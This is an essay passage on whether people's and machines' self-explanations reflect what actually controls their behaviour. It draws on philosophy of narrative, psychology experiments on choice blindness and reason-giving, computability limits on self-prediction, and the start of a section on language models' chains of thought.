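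Velleman also thinks the narrator's influence is limited. If someone badly wants to stay at the office, saying "I'm leaving" may not get her out of her chair, which he counts as weakness of will. If she is certain to leave whatever she says, she is only reporting a fact when she says "I'm leaving". But her story may still settle whether she goes home, goes for a drink or takes a walk. So the narrator has most influence when a person's motives are closely balanced or leave the details open.

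Ismael compares the self-description to the head of a huge bureaucracy that mostly runs itself. The head sets long-term goals and sometimes intervenes, but does not know what happens in each office from day to day. In *On Being Someone*, Ismael (2014) goes further and allows that people may govern themselves less, and rationalise more after the event, than they used to think. She still counts routine actions as things that people do, because people can bring them under deliberate control. A driver can do this with her gear changes, for example, but not with her white blood cells.

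This is a reasonable test of which actions belong to a person, but it doesn't show that her self-description controlled them. If a passenger asks the driver why she changed to a lower gear, the driver, like the woman at the window, may have to infer the reason.

Menary's second objection is that a story about a life needs someone to have lived it. When a cricket ball hit him on the arm, he argues, the pain was not in a collection of stories. He thinks the living, feeling body comes before the stories, and that the agent who decides is the whole person, who uses stories as tools. The objection has some force against Dennett but less against Velleman, who uses "Gilbert" as the name of the whole robot and treats the narrative module as only the part that makes the robot a single agent.

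### What chooses the story?

If the narrative module decides where Gilbert goes, something must determine what the module writes. Velleman says it picks the most coherent continuation. He suggests that an action continues the story coherently if the robot's current routines would explain it well. For a person, the action should make sense in light of her beliefs and desires. Velleman can't define the most coherent continuation as the action Gilbert has most reason to take, because he thinks reasons support an action when it would continue the story coherently, so the definition would be circular.

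This means the routines strongly influence the story. When one is much stronger than the rest, it usually also provides the best explanation, so the module will tend to announce what the robot would have done anyway. When the routines are about equally strong, the module can determine what the robot does, but the routines then give it little basis for choosing. Velleman's solution is that the module keeps adding detail about the robot's circumstances and internal states until one continuation of the story fits better. If so, the module steers the robot partly through the details it includes. For example, someone who can't decide between going home and staying at work may be swayed by whether her account of the day happens to mention that she skipped lunch.

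Velleman also allows that a routine might send the robot to a particular destination by causing the module to announce that destination. The announcement would then steer the robot, but the module would be more like a loudspeaker that the routines compete to use. Dennett could say that the narrator is then itself like the termite colony. This would not trouble Ismael, because she accepts that many subsystems produce the story together. She cares that they arrive at a single account and that the rest of the system acts on it.

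The story can describe Gilbert's drive to act consistently with it, but could not have created that drive. Without the drive, adding the line "Gilbert always keeps its word" would not change what the robot does. So at least one part of the controlling system has to be in place before the story can control anything. Velleman puts the drive inside the narrative module, which makes it part of the narrator but not part of what the narrator writes.

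Whether people have such a drive is a question for psychologists. In the next essay in *Self to Self*, Velleman traces the idea to the psychologist Prescott Lecky, whose book on self-consistency came out in 1945. Lecky thought that some intelligent students kept spelling badly despite years of extra teaching because they had come to see themselves as poor spellers. Velleman considers this exaggerated, but hopes that a wish to be consistent is one cause of behaviour among several. He says that his reasons for wanting to believe this are philosophical rather than empirical, and that most philosophers find it implausible. Lecky's example shows that a drive for consistency can make people keep acting in line with a harmful story about themselves as easily as a good one.

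In *Moving Stories*, Ward (2019) argues that Velleman conflates two kinds of consistency. Rational consistency requires a person's actions to fit her beliefs, desires and plans. The other kind is narrative, and is found in a good story, which arouses an emotion, complicates it and resolves it. Velleman first treated narrative consistency as a friendlier description of rational consistency, but later accepted that they can conflict. For example, a doctoral student may persist with a hopeless thesis because quitting would leave those years without a satisfying ending, even if it would be rational to quit.

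Ward thinks that because the two kinds can occur separately, Velleman no longer has grounds for saying that the narrator acts for reasons. Myths can be emotionally satisfying even when their events make little rational sense, so wanting one's life to be a good story is not obviously the same as wanting to act reasonably. Velleman could appeal instead to the drive for rational consistency, but Ward objects that Velleman never explains where this drive comes from. Ward thinks that telling someone to build an agent with this drive is little more helpful than telling them to add an immaterial soul.

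Ward's own solution reverses the order, starting with simple emotional patterns such as the suspense and relief that make a baby enjoy peek-a-boo. He then imagines a creature that likes familiar patterns, wants to please others and grows up among people who explain behaviour by beliefs and desires. It would learn to make its own behaviour intelligible to them and come to want to act in ways that make sense. This is a more plausible origin for the drive than simply adding it to an agent, although Ward leaves the evidence for another occasion. As in Kosoy's proposal, the people around the agent set the standard. They will encourage behaviour that fits an explanation they find acceptable, but that explanation may not give the real causes of the behaviour.

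### People who don't live by a story

The philosopher Galen Strawson denies that he lives this way. In a passage Ward quotes, he writes, "I have no sense of my life as a narrative with form". If narrative is essential to being an agent, Strawson must be either mistaken about himself or not fully an agent. He thinks that people who call narrative essential are generalising from their own case.

Velleman has a good answer to part of this, because his theory does not need a life story. He thinks people tell many small stories, about eating a meal, answering the phone or even scratching an itch, and never combine most of them. But another of Strawson's objections, which Menary quotes, applies to small stories. If making coffee counts as living by a narrative just because the steps have to come in the right order, the claim that people live by narratives is trivial. Velleman can avoid this if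 he counts only stories that affect what people do. Making coffee out of habit would then not count, even though it follows a sequence, but saying "I'm having tea today" would count if it led the speaker to reach for the teapot.

Ward suggests that Strawson might follow emotional patterns without noticing them, and thinks it is up to Strawson to show otherwise. Putting the burden on Strawson seems unfair, since any theory of this kind could then explain away the people it doesn't fit. Velleman later conceded, partly because of reports like Strawson's, that seeing one's life as a story is to some extent optional. But Strawson's report describes how his life seems to him, so it can't settle whether saying "I'm going home" ever gets him out of the office.

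## Do stated reasons change what people do next?

People who are about to leave the office are more likely to say "I'm going home", so watching who says it and who leaves isn't enough to find out whether saying it makes anyone leave. Experimenters have to choose at random who says it and then compare what people do.

In their 2011 review, *Do Conscious Thoughts Cause Behavior?*, Roy Baumeister, E. J. Masicampo and Kathleen Vohs collected experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to think about something, such as a plan or a past event, and then measured their behaviour. They concluded that conscious thoughts do cause behaviour, but mostly indirectly and after a delay. On this view, a thought may have little effect on a wrist movement half a second later but a large effect on what someone does next week.

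Experimenters can assign people only an instruction to think something, not the thought itself, and the instruction may also affect behaviour through processes people are unaware of. This is a problem for claims about consciousness, but less so for *mutual influence*, which does not depend on whether the thought was conscious.

### Choosing between the same faces again

In the photograph experiments, people explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people would choose that face the next time. Forty people chose a face from each of 15 pairs, and the experimenter swapped three of each person's choices. The participants then chose from all the pairs again, without swaps, and finally rated each face by itself.

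People chose the same face again 93.3% of the time when there had been no swap, but only 56.6% of the time after a swap. When they had missed the swap, they did so 43.8% of the time, so they usually picked the face they had first rejected. However, people may miss swaps mainly when they have no strong preference, so the 56.6% figure, which covers all swaps, is safer. In the final ratings, people preferred their original choice by 1.2 points out of 10 if there had been no swap and by only 0.2 if there had.

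The card trick also solves an old problem in testing whether choosing something makes people like it more. Psychologists had long thought it does, because people rate items higher after choosing them. In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that ratings could rise this way even if choosing changed nothing. A first rating is imprecise, and a choice gives more information about what the person already preferred, so a second rating will tend to agree with the choice. In the swapped trials, the experimenter determines which face people believe they chose, so an existing preference wouldn't explain a higher rating for that face. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman pooled experiments designed to avoid the problem and concluded that the effect is real. The effect may not extend to every kind of choice, since a large preregistered experiment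 with monetary lotteries did not find it.

Johansson and colleagues also checked whether people had grown to like the rejected face because they had looked at it for longer. In a second experiment, 20 people went through the usual swaps and repeated their first choice 61.6% of the time. Another 20 looked at the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing that they had rejected it, and repeated their first choice 78.3% of the time. Looking longer doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, though the groups were small.

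Neither experiment can separate the effect of explaining a choice from the effect of believing one had made it, because everyone who received a swapped face also explained it. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, asked for explanations on only half the trials. They then measured how much higher people rated the chosen face than the rejected one, in standard deviations:

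| What happened after the choice | Same day | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained the real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained the swapped face | 0.38 | 0.55 |

People had a stronger preference after explaining a real choice and a weaker one after explaining a swapped choice. But they saw a face again only when they had to explain choosing it, so the extra look may have contributed to these differences. Two weeks later, the differences had disappeared among the 25 people who returned.

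### Political opinions a week later

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested opinions that people might be expected to hold more firmly. In two experiments, 140 and then 232 people in Sweden marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 proposals, such as returning schools to state control. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them. The tablet had secretly moved two of those four answers to the other side of the scale, so that someone who had opposed a proposal now appeared to support it.

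Half the participants only had to read out each answer and say what it meant. The other half also had to explain why they held that opinion. Everyone could correct their answers, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. They rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

The table combines the two experiments. It shows how far opinions had moved towards the altered answer, in millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale.

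| Altered answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, without giving reasons | about 20 | about 10 |
| Accepted and gave reasons | about 30 | about 20 |
| Corrected, without giving reasons | about 3 | about 2 |
| Corrected, when asked for reasons | about 4 | about 2 |

A week after people accepted an altered answer, 41% of their ratings in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the opposite side of the scale from their original opinion. For answers the tablet had not altered, the figures were 12% and 17%.

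Strandberg and colleagues conclude that giving reasons made the shift larger. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because participants' own corrections determined which answers counted as accepted. Those who had to give reasons corrected about ten percentage points more of the altered answers. The answers they still accepted may have been ones they cared less about and would have changed more easily anyway. Across all altered answers, accepted or corrected, giving reasons added only about 3 millimetres to the shift measured minutes later, and this was not statistically reliable in either experiment. People who talked longer about an accepted answer did not shift more.

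The evidence for the effect of the alteration is much stronger, because the tablet altered a random selection of answers. Across all altered answers, opinions moved further than for unaltered answers, by about 12 millimetres within minutes and 5 to 7 millimetres after a week.

A replication project discussed in *When replication fails* (2024) provides better evidence that producing arguments has its own effect. Nearly 4,900 people in many laboratories took part, some writing essays against their own opinions and others writing about something neutral. Those who argued against their own view ended up closer to the opposing view than those who wrote neutral essays. It made no difference whether the researchers had stressed that people were free to refuse. The neutral essays didn't make people think about the issue, so simply thinking about it may account for some of the change.

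### A false explanation that becomes partly true

Suppose a man opposes state control of schools, but the tablet wrongly shows that he supports it. He accepts this and explains that the state would share out money more fairly. His explanation is false, because he didn't support the proposal. If he supports it a week later, partly because of what he said, he could give the same explanation again, and it might then be partly true.

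This is *mutual influence*, and it does not require the original explanation to be accurate. The robot that parks in the workshop because of a "wheel damaged" entry in its log is a similar case. The effect also partly supports Velleman's idea that people make their stories about themselves true, although these people did not know that the story was new.

The experiments show that people moved towards the position, but not that the particular reason they gave caused the change. A man who praised dark hair after a swap might later prefer that woman without caring any more about hair colour than before. Researchers could test this by showing him new pairs of faces. If he now favoured dark hair, his reason would have become a cause of his choices.

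The effect also makes accuracy harder to measure. If researchers ask for reasons first and record choices afterwards, the two may match because people acted on what they had said. Morris and colleagues avoided this in their study of homes and films by asking for the weights only after people had finished choosing.

How the influence works is unsettled. Johansson and colleagues think people infer their preferences from what they believe they chose, much as they would infer someone else's. Memory probably plays a part. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people accepted altered versions of their own answers, and 68% of their answers to a later memory questionnaire moved towards the alteration. They changed only 19% of the unaltered answers. *The right face at the wrong place* lists other possibilities, including discomfort at disagreeing with oneself and a wish to be consistent.

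Believing that they chose something may make people like it more, even after they learn that they didn't choose it. In one experiment in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, people thought they were choosing between two faces, then learned that the selection had been random. They still rated the "chosen" face higher than before.

The new opinions may also have little effect on people's other views. In *Depolarizing American voters*, researchers altered people's answers comparing Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump to look more open-minded. People rarely noticed the changes and readily justified the altered answers, but their overall ratings of the candidates' competence were no different from a control group's. None of these political studies measured how people voted.

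### Plans that name their own trigger

Plans provide evidence about behaviour outside a questionnaire. *Implementation intentions* (2015) defines intentions as instructions that people give themselves. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments in which researchers had strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions grew stronger by 0.66 standard deviations, but behaviour changed by only 0.36 standard deviations.

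An *implementation intention* adds a situation and a response to the goal. "I intend to work less" becomes "If it is six o'clock, then I will leave the office." Peter Gollwitzer and Sheeran pooled 94 tests of such plans in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, also in 2006, and found that they improved goal achievement by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. At that size, the average person with a plan does better than about 74% of people without one. A 2024 meta-analysis of 642 tests found effects of 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the outcome. Plans worked better if they had the if-then form, if people rehearsed them, and if people strongly wanted to reach the goal.

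Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that an if-then plan creates a strong link between a cue and a response, so that the cue itself starts the action. In Norman and Shallice's terms, the person gives a schema a new trigger condition. Someone who has planned to get up when the clock shows six may then do so without deliberating.

If a colleague then asks why she is leaving, "because it's six" is an accurate answer. She described this cause in advance, and describing it helped make it a cause. This is the best case for an explanation that controls behaviour, but it explains little, because the plan specifies when she will leave and not why she wants to work less. It is also another case of *mutual influence*, since the plan works through a link she set up earlier and she doesn't need to be saying anything to herself at six o'clock.

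### Keeping a task in mind with words

Researchers can test whether inner speech affects what people do by disrupting it. In experiments that Michael Emerson and Akira Miyake published in 2003, people worked through lists of arithmetic problems. On some lists they had to alternate between adding and subtracting, which takes longer than repeating one operation. This extra time, called the *switch cost*, rose sharply when people had to repeat irrelevant syllables aloud but not when they tapped a foot, so a second task alone was not enough to cause the increase.

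Repeating the syllables did much less harm when plus and minus signs on the page showed which operation came next. Making the sums harder did not increase the harm. Emerson and Miyake concluded that people silently name the next task to remind themselves of it. This fits Duncan's experiments on goal neglect, in which people failed to follow a rule during a trial but could state it when asked.

A 2004 experiment by Miyake, Emerson and colleagues supported this. People sorted objects by colour or shape, following a cue given before each object. Blocking inner speech increased the extra time they needed when switching between the two tasks if the cue was only the first letter of "colour" or "shape", but not if it was the whole word. In 2008, Jutta Kray and colleagues had people name the next task aloud. This reduced the extra time needed to switch, while naming something irrelevant increased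 it.

Johanne Nedergaard, Mikkel Wallentin and Gary Lupyan reviewed such interference experiments in 2023 and also concluded that people use inner speech to cue themselves. But a year later, Nedergaard and Lupyan reported that people who say they have little or no inner speech switched tasks about as well as people who say they have a lot. Some of those with little or none may have found other ways to remind themselves.

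These results count against the *same mechanism* sense, at least if inner speech is the explaining system. People still switched without inner speech, but more slowly. The words they used were also instructions, such as "add", not reasons for adding.

### Reasons that lead people astray

If reasons can influence choices, bad reasons should be able to make choices worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already rated for quality. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Their ratings correlated with the experts' at about 0.11, compared with about 0.55 for the other students. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses, and those who had analysed their reasons agreed less with experts about which courses were good.

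JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making* gives the usual interpretation, which is that introspection drew people's attention to noticeable features that didn't matter much. A jam's lumpiness, for example, is easier to describe than its taste. People then adopted the opinion that their reasons supported. A critic could ask why students should like what experts like, since taste in jam is partly personal.

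Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) avoided this problem by asking people how they felt about their own choices. Students looked at five posters, two reproductions of paintings and three humorous pictures of animals. Half wrote about why they liked or disliked each poster, and everyone then took one home. Of those who had written reasons, 36% chose a humorous poster, compared with 5% of the other students. When the researchers called three weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

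Wilson and colleagues think people's original feelings came back after the reasons lost their influence. Opinions in the Swedish experiments also moved partway back within a week. So a stated reason may sway one decision without permanently changing the preferences behind it. Even a temporary effect can do harm if the decision is hard to reverse.

A reader commenting on Mind Hacks' *When giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013) objected that the poster study concerned only aesthetic taste and might not apply to other decisions. Other experiments partly support this objection. In 1999, Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine found that basketball fans predicted results less accurately after analysing their reasons, so the harm is not confined to taste. However, John McMackin and Paul Slovic reported in 2000 that giving reasons harmed people's judgements of advertisements but improved their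 performance on a more analytical task. Giving reasons probably helps when people can put the important considerations into words. The original studies were small, particularly the ones on jam and posters.

### Other people's words

All this evidence for mutual influence faces the same objection. Other people's words also change what we do, yet we don't count those people as part of the system that controls our behaviour. In a 2016 study by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, a ten-minute doorstep conversation with a canvasser moved people's attitudes to transgender people by about 10 points out of 100. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe it, and they were still eating fewer egg-salad sandwiches four months later.

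The experiments on inner speech strengthen the objection. A printed plus sign had much the same effect as silently saying "add", so the words seem to have worked as a reminder that could equally have come from outside the person. If-then plans are similar, since experimenters often supply the wording.

People's own words may still influence them more than other people's words do. In 1954, Irving Janis and Bert King found that people who argued for a position aloud changed their minds more than people who did not. But this greater influence does not show that the system that explains behaviour also controls it.

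The test with subtle visual cues that Morris and colleagues propose could support *shared representation*, but establishing the *same mechanism* would require more evidence. Researchers would have to disrupt the processes that produce someone's reasons, not just her speech, and find that she also lost control of the behaviour those reasons explain. They would also have to show that changing the reason while she was acting directly changed the action. If the change worked only when she could hear or remember what she had said, her words would be influencing her much as a passenger's words influence a driver.

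## Could any system give a complete and current account of its own control?

The people in these experiments could report only part of what controlled their behaviour, but a better-designed agent might report all of it. An engineer who wants a robot whose explaining system always gives a complete and current account of its controlling system might worry about three separate problems. The account might have to contain itself, giving it might change the controlling system, or it might be too long to give. The first problem is less serious than it looks.

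### A program that contains its own description

A complete account of a system that describes itself would have to include the describing. That seems to require a description inside the description, another inside that one, and so on without end. But a short instruction in English avoids the problem:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

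Anyone who follows this instruction prints it word for word. The series never starts, because the reader uses the quoted words twice, once as the instruction and once as the quotation. Programmers call a program that prints its own text this way a *quine*, and can write one in any general-purpose programming language.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved a more general result, the *recursion theorem*, in 1938. Take any program Q that accepts two inputs, the text of a program and some data. There is then a program p that, given data y, does exactly what Q would do with p's own text and y:

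p(y) = Q(p, y).

If Q counts the letters in the text it receives, p counts the letters in its own text. Q could also simulate the program step by step or translate it into plain English. So the engineer can write a planner that contains its own entire program and reads it while choosing a route. If a reporter reads the same text, the two have a *shared representation* of the rules the robot follows.

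However, a program's text stays the same while it runs, but the machine's state keeps changing, including the robot's charge estimate, position and half-finished calculations. A memory of n bits has no room for a separate n-bit copy of itself. The robot also can't keep a full log of events if recording a step takes another step, because it would then have to record each act of recording and would never return to driving.

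According to *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009), Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a physical predictor cannot describe its own act of describing and cannot hold enough information about itself to predict its future accurately. The engineer can partly answer the first point, because one line in the program, "record each step of the route", covers every act of recording without listing them all. That gives her a complete account of the rules, but not of the current state.

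### Foreseeing one's own decisions

A robot that holds its whole program still can't always predict what it will do. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. Suppose a program H could do this. By the recursion theorem, someone could then write a program D that obtains its own text, uses H to determine whether D will finish, and does the opposite. H would be wrong about D, so H can't exist. Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1951 that the same limit applies to every non-trivial question about what programs do, such as whether they ever print a particular word.

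These proofs rule out a method that works for every program, but many programs are easy to predict. The proofs also assume unlimited memory. A robot with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ states, so if it receives no new input, it must either finish within that many steps or return to an earlier state and loop forever. A larger computer could simulate the robot to find out which. But even 100 bits allow about 10³⁰ states, so this is seldom practical.

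Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies the argument to decisions and adds a time limit. His "deciders" answer yes-or-no questions, and if one has not answered within time T, its silence counts as a no. It is now possible to compute what any decider will answer, but not always quickly enough to be useful:

1. Number all the deciders and all the questions, and suppose that some method can predict any decider's answer to any question within time T.
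2. Use it to build a new decider, g. When g receives question number k, it predicts how decider k would answer question k and gives the opposite answer.
3. If the method is fast enough, g also answers within time T, so g is on the list and has a number of its own.
4. Give g the question with that number. It must give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible.

So any general method must sometimes take longer than the decider itself. Lloyd applies the same reasoning to a decider that answers questions about its own future decisions, and concludes that "it is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself". He thinks this is why people feel free even if their decisions are fully determined in advance.

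Lloyd goes too far when he writes that no decider can know her decision beforehand without in effect simulating the whole process. His proof shows that no single shortcut works for all decisions, but particular decisions can still have shortcuts. If a decider counts to a million and then says yes, anyone who reads its program can know the answer long before it finishes. Lloyd's own example is better. For years he studied the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe, feeling that anything was possible, and then ordered the same half plate of chiles rellenos, as his wife always knew he would.

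Popper had tried to reach a similar conclusion from Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. He asked whether a computer could predict if it would later be able to answer a question of this kind about the information it would then hold. Since the later question is undecidable, he thought the prediction must be too. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a computer that prints an error message whenever it receives a mathematical question, and everyone could predict the error message. Their reply seems right, because people's everyday choices rarely depend on settling whether arithmetic is consistent.

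All these limits concern prediction. An agent that kept a record of the steps that led to a decision can use that record to explain the decision afterwards.

### Announcements that change what they describe

Suppose an agent announces that it will do r, and then does f(r), where the function f describes how it responds to its own announcement. The announcement is accurate only if

f(r) = r.

Mathematicians call such an r a *fixed point* of f. AI researchers apply the idea to systems whose predictions affect the world. In *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson call a prediction a fixed point if it matches what the system believes about the world after making that prediction.

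Take three people who may go home at six or stay at the office:

| Agent | After announcing "home" | After announcing "stay" | Accurate announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrarian | Stays | Goes home | None |
| Indifferent to her announcement | Goes home | Goes home | "Home" |
| Keeps her word | Goes home | Stays | "Home" and "stay" |

The contrarian is not irrational or mysterious. A few lines of code can behave as she does, by outputting 1 after receiving 0 and 0 after receiving 1. Her behaviour is also determined. If she always announces "stay" when she can't find an accurate announcement, an observer who keeps quiet can predict that she will go home. She can work this out too, but announcing it would make it false.

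*An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) makes the stronger claim that a contrarian who knows everything the predictor knows, and has time to work out the prediction, can defy it even if the predictor keeps it secret. Scriven concludes that the predictor's information either implies a false prediction or implies none. Rummens and Cuypers accept that the predictor will fail but reject this conclusion, because in a deterministic world complete information about the past does imply what she will do. The predictor still can't use that information to predict her choice, because making the prediction is an event in that world and helps to determine what she chooses. An observer outside the universe would not have this problem. The distinction between what the information implies and what a predictor inside the world can do with it also answers Takács, who thinks the paradox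 shows that scientific determinism contradicts itself.

The person who keeps her word has the opposite difficulty. Like Velleman's robot Gilbert, she can make either announcement come true, so wanting to be accurate doesn't help her choose between them. Bank runs work similarly. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) models people who do whatever they expect others to do, and finds that a forecaster whom everyone believes can make a correct public prediction even when no correct private one is possible, because the public prediction brings about what it predicts.

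Accuracy is therefore better evidence of self-knowledge in some agents than in others. If the indifferent person regularly announces the action she then takes, she must know something about how she will choose. Someone who keeps her word needs to know only that she keeps it, because the mutual influence between her announcements and her actions is enough to make them agree.

### Announcing a matter of degree

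An agent with no accurate yes-or-no announcement may still have an accurate announcement of degree. Suppose a man announces what share of next month's working days he will leave the office by six. The larger the share he announces, the more virtuous he feels and the less he tries. His response is

f(r) = 0.8 − 0.5r,

where r lies between 0 and 1. If he announces 0.8, he leaves on time on 0.4 of the days. If he announces 0.4, he manages 0.6. To find the accurate announcement, set f(r) equal to r:

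r = 0.8 − 0.5r, so 1.5r = 0.8 and r ≈ 0.533.

If he announces about 53%, he will leave on time on about 53% of days, even though his announcement still affects what he does.

In 1954, economists proved that this works for a broad class of responses. Grunberg and Modigliani studied public forecasts of market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied election polls. Both used a theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. In the simplest case, f is continuous, meaning it has no jumps, and it turns every number from 0 to 1 into a number in that range. At r = 0, f(r) can't be below r, and at r = 1 it can't be above r, so the two must be equal for some r from 0 to 1. A forecaster can therefore, in principle, publish a forecast that takes account of its own effect.

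This result shows that a fixed point exists, but not how to find it. To find it, as Palacio-Vera points out, the forecaster has to know the whole function, including how far people will believe the forecast, because the correct forecast depends on the degree of belief. The man at the office would have to know how he responds to his own announcements, which is a fact about his controlling system.

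Trial and error can sometimes replace this knowledge. If the man announces 0.8 and then always announces the previous month's result, his announcements run 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.55 and so on, approaching 0.533. This method can fail when f(r) = 1 − r, as with Scriven's imagined contrarian, who does something (100 − r)% of the time when the prediction is r%. If the first announcement is 0.8, the announcements alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever. An announcement of 0.5 would still be accurate, though Scriven does not mention it.

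The assumption of continuity also matters. If a person announces the fraction r of days on which he will leave on time, then leaves on time every day when r is less than half and never otherwise, no announcement can be accurate, because his response jumps from 1 to 0 without equalling r. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in a well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. By contrast, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* reports that accurate prediction of social events is always possible, however the predictions affect them. The two results need not conflict, since they rely on different models and different standards of accuracy.

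### Believing a prediction about oneself

The Scottish brain scientist Donald MacKay thought that merely believing a description of oneself causes a deeper problem than responding to what one has said. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), he imagines a super-scientist who can see everything in a woman's brain and calculate what will happen next. If the scientist shows her a description of the part that controls her breathing, the excitement of reading it may change her breathing. He can allow for this by writing a description that will be correct once she has read it, which amounts to finding a fixed point.

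MacKay (1970), in *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, argues that a person can't be given a complete and current account of the part of her brain that stores her beliefs. If a scientist wrote such an account and she believed it, that part of her brain would change and the account would be out of date. She would be wrong to believe it, even if it was accurate while the scientist kept it to himself. MacKay concludes that a choice she faces is "logically indeterminate" for her until she makes it, even if her brain is a machine that obeys strict laws. He contrasts this with the date of an eclipse, which anyone who accepts the astronomer's premises has to accept.

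MacKay's argument works for a description of a person's brain as it was before she read the description. It is weaker for a description of her brain afterwards, because the scientist needs only a description that becomes correct when she believes it. MacKay does not prove that no such description ever exists, and quines show that a text can take account of itself without contradiction.

According to Coghill's *A critical analysis of Donald M. MacKay's contribution to theology and science* (2023), MacKay agreed that the woman would be right to believe a prediction that her belief made true. But she wouldn't be wrong to disbelieve it, since her disbelief would make it false. MacKay therefore thought the decision was still up to her. Coghill objects that she might be unable to disbelieve it. If someone read Coghill's brain before a hotel breakfast and told him he would have the full English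 without beans, he would believe this and be right. Rummens and Cuypers object to MacKay's idea of truth, which requires a true prediction to stay true whether or not anyone reveals or believes it. Few predictions about people would meet this requirement, because what people learn affects what they do.

MacKay's answer may help to defend free will, but he concedes that a person can sometimes correctly believe an account of what she is about to do, which is what matters for self-explanation.

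### Reports that leave things out

An account can also be too small for what it describes. A controller with n bits of state can be in 2ⁿ states, and a report of k bits can take only 2ᵏ forms. If k is smaller than n, some states must share a report, and each possible report covers 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ states on average. With 30 bits of state and a 10-bit report, each report covers about a million states on average.

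A smaller case shows what gets lost. Suppose the delivery robot's planner keeps four bits, which register whether the battery is low, whether the depot has recalled the robot, whether the motor is hot and whether the road is blocked. It turns back if any of these is true. The four bits allow 16 states, but the reporter has only two bits, enough for four messages:

| Message | When the robot shows it | States covered |
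|---|---|---|
| "On course" | Nothing is wrong | 1 |
| "Battery low" | The battery is low, whatever else is wrong | 8 |
| "Recalled" | There is a recall order and the battery is fine | 4 |
| "Other fault" | The motor is hot or the road is blocked, with no recall and a good battery | 3 |

A customer who only wants to know whether her parcel is coming can tell from the message, because the robot continues under "on course" and turns back under the other three. But an engineer can't tell from "battery low" whether a fresh battery would have kept the robot going, because in seven of the eight states that produce that message, something else is also wrong and the robot would have turned back anyway.

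How often this misleads her depends on how often those states occur. If a recall, a hot motor and a blocked road each happen independently on 1% of trips, a fresh battery would have been enough on about 97% of the trips that ended with "battery low". A compressed report can therefore usually work well but fail when several things go wrong together. Simplified self-models such as Graziano's attention schema can be useful for the same reason, as long as the details they leave out rarely affect what the agent should do next.

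If the engineer asked for more detail, the robot could send two two-bit messages, enough to distinguish all 16 states, but the first might be out of date by the time it sent the second. The robot could stop until it had finished reporting, but then it wouldn't be delivering anything. For a controller with far more than four bits, a report through a narrow channel will be incomplete or somewhat out of date, unless the states that occur are few enough for a short report to tell them apart.

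A robot that uses the *same mechanism* to control and explain its behaviour still has this limit, so it could report that its battery caused a turn when the heat had caused it.

Predicting an action takes much less information than explaining it. With a single bit, the robot can correctly announce on every trip whether it is about to turn back. If it always gave "battery low" as the reason, its predictions would still be correct, but the reason would be wrong in seven of the 15 states that make it turn back.

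## Do language models' self-explanations come from what drives their answers?

The engineer could overwrite the delivery robot's charge estimate and see whether its message changed. Nobody can run that test on a person's reasons for closing a window, but researchers can come close with a *language model*, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue a given text. A language model can answer questions about itself in plain English, and researchers with full access to the model can read and change any number inside it.

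### Why the order of the words matters

A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose someone asks it which of two trains arrives first. It produces each token of its reply like this:

1. It turns every token so far, including the question and anything it has already written, into a list of numbers.
2. The lists pass through many layers of calculation. In each layer, a process called *attention* copies information from the lists for earlier tokens into the list for the latest one.
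3. The last layer gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score, and the program picks one, usually one with a high score.
4. The new token joins the text, and the process starts again.

A reason that the model gives after answering "the express" cannot have affected that answer. A *chain of thought* is reasoning that the model writes before its answer. The model might write that the express leaves at 2.10 and takes 50 minutes, so it arrives at 3.00. The model then computes its answer from text that includes "3.00", so the chain can both explain the answer and be part of the system that controls it. Companies train *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought.

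We can't tell where a model's explanation comes from by whether it appears before or after the answer. A chain of thought written first can influence the answer, but the model can still attend directly to the question and may get its answer from there without using the chain. An explanation written afterwards may still draw on the internal states that led to the answer, because attention can retrieve those states if an earlier layer computed them.

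A language model's explanation may not come from what drove its answer, even though one network produces both. In people, one brain produces both behaviour and explanations, and the experiments on patients and typists still found differences between the two.

### Cutting and rewriting the chain

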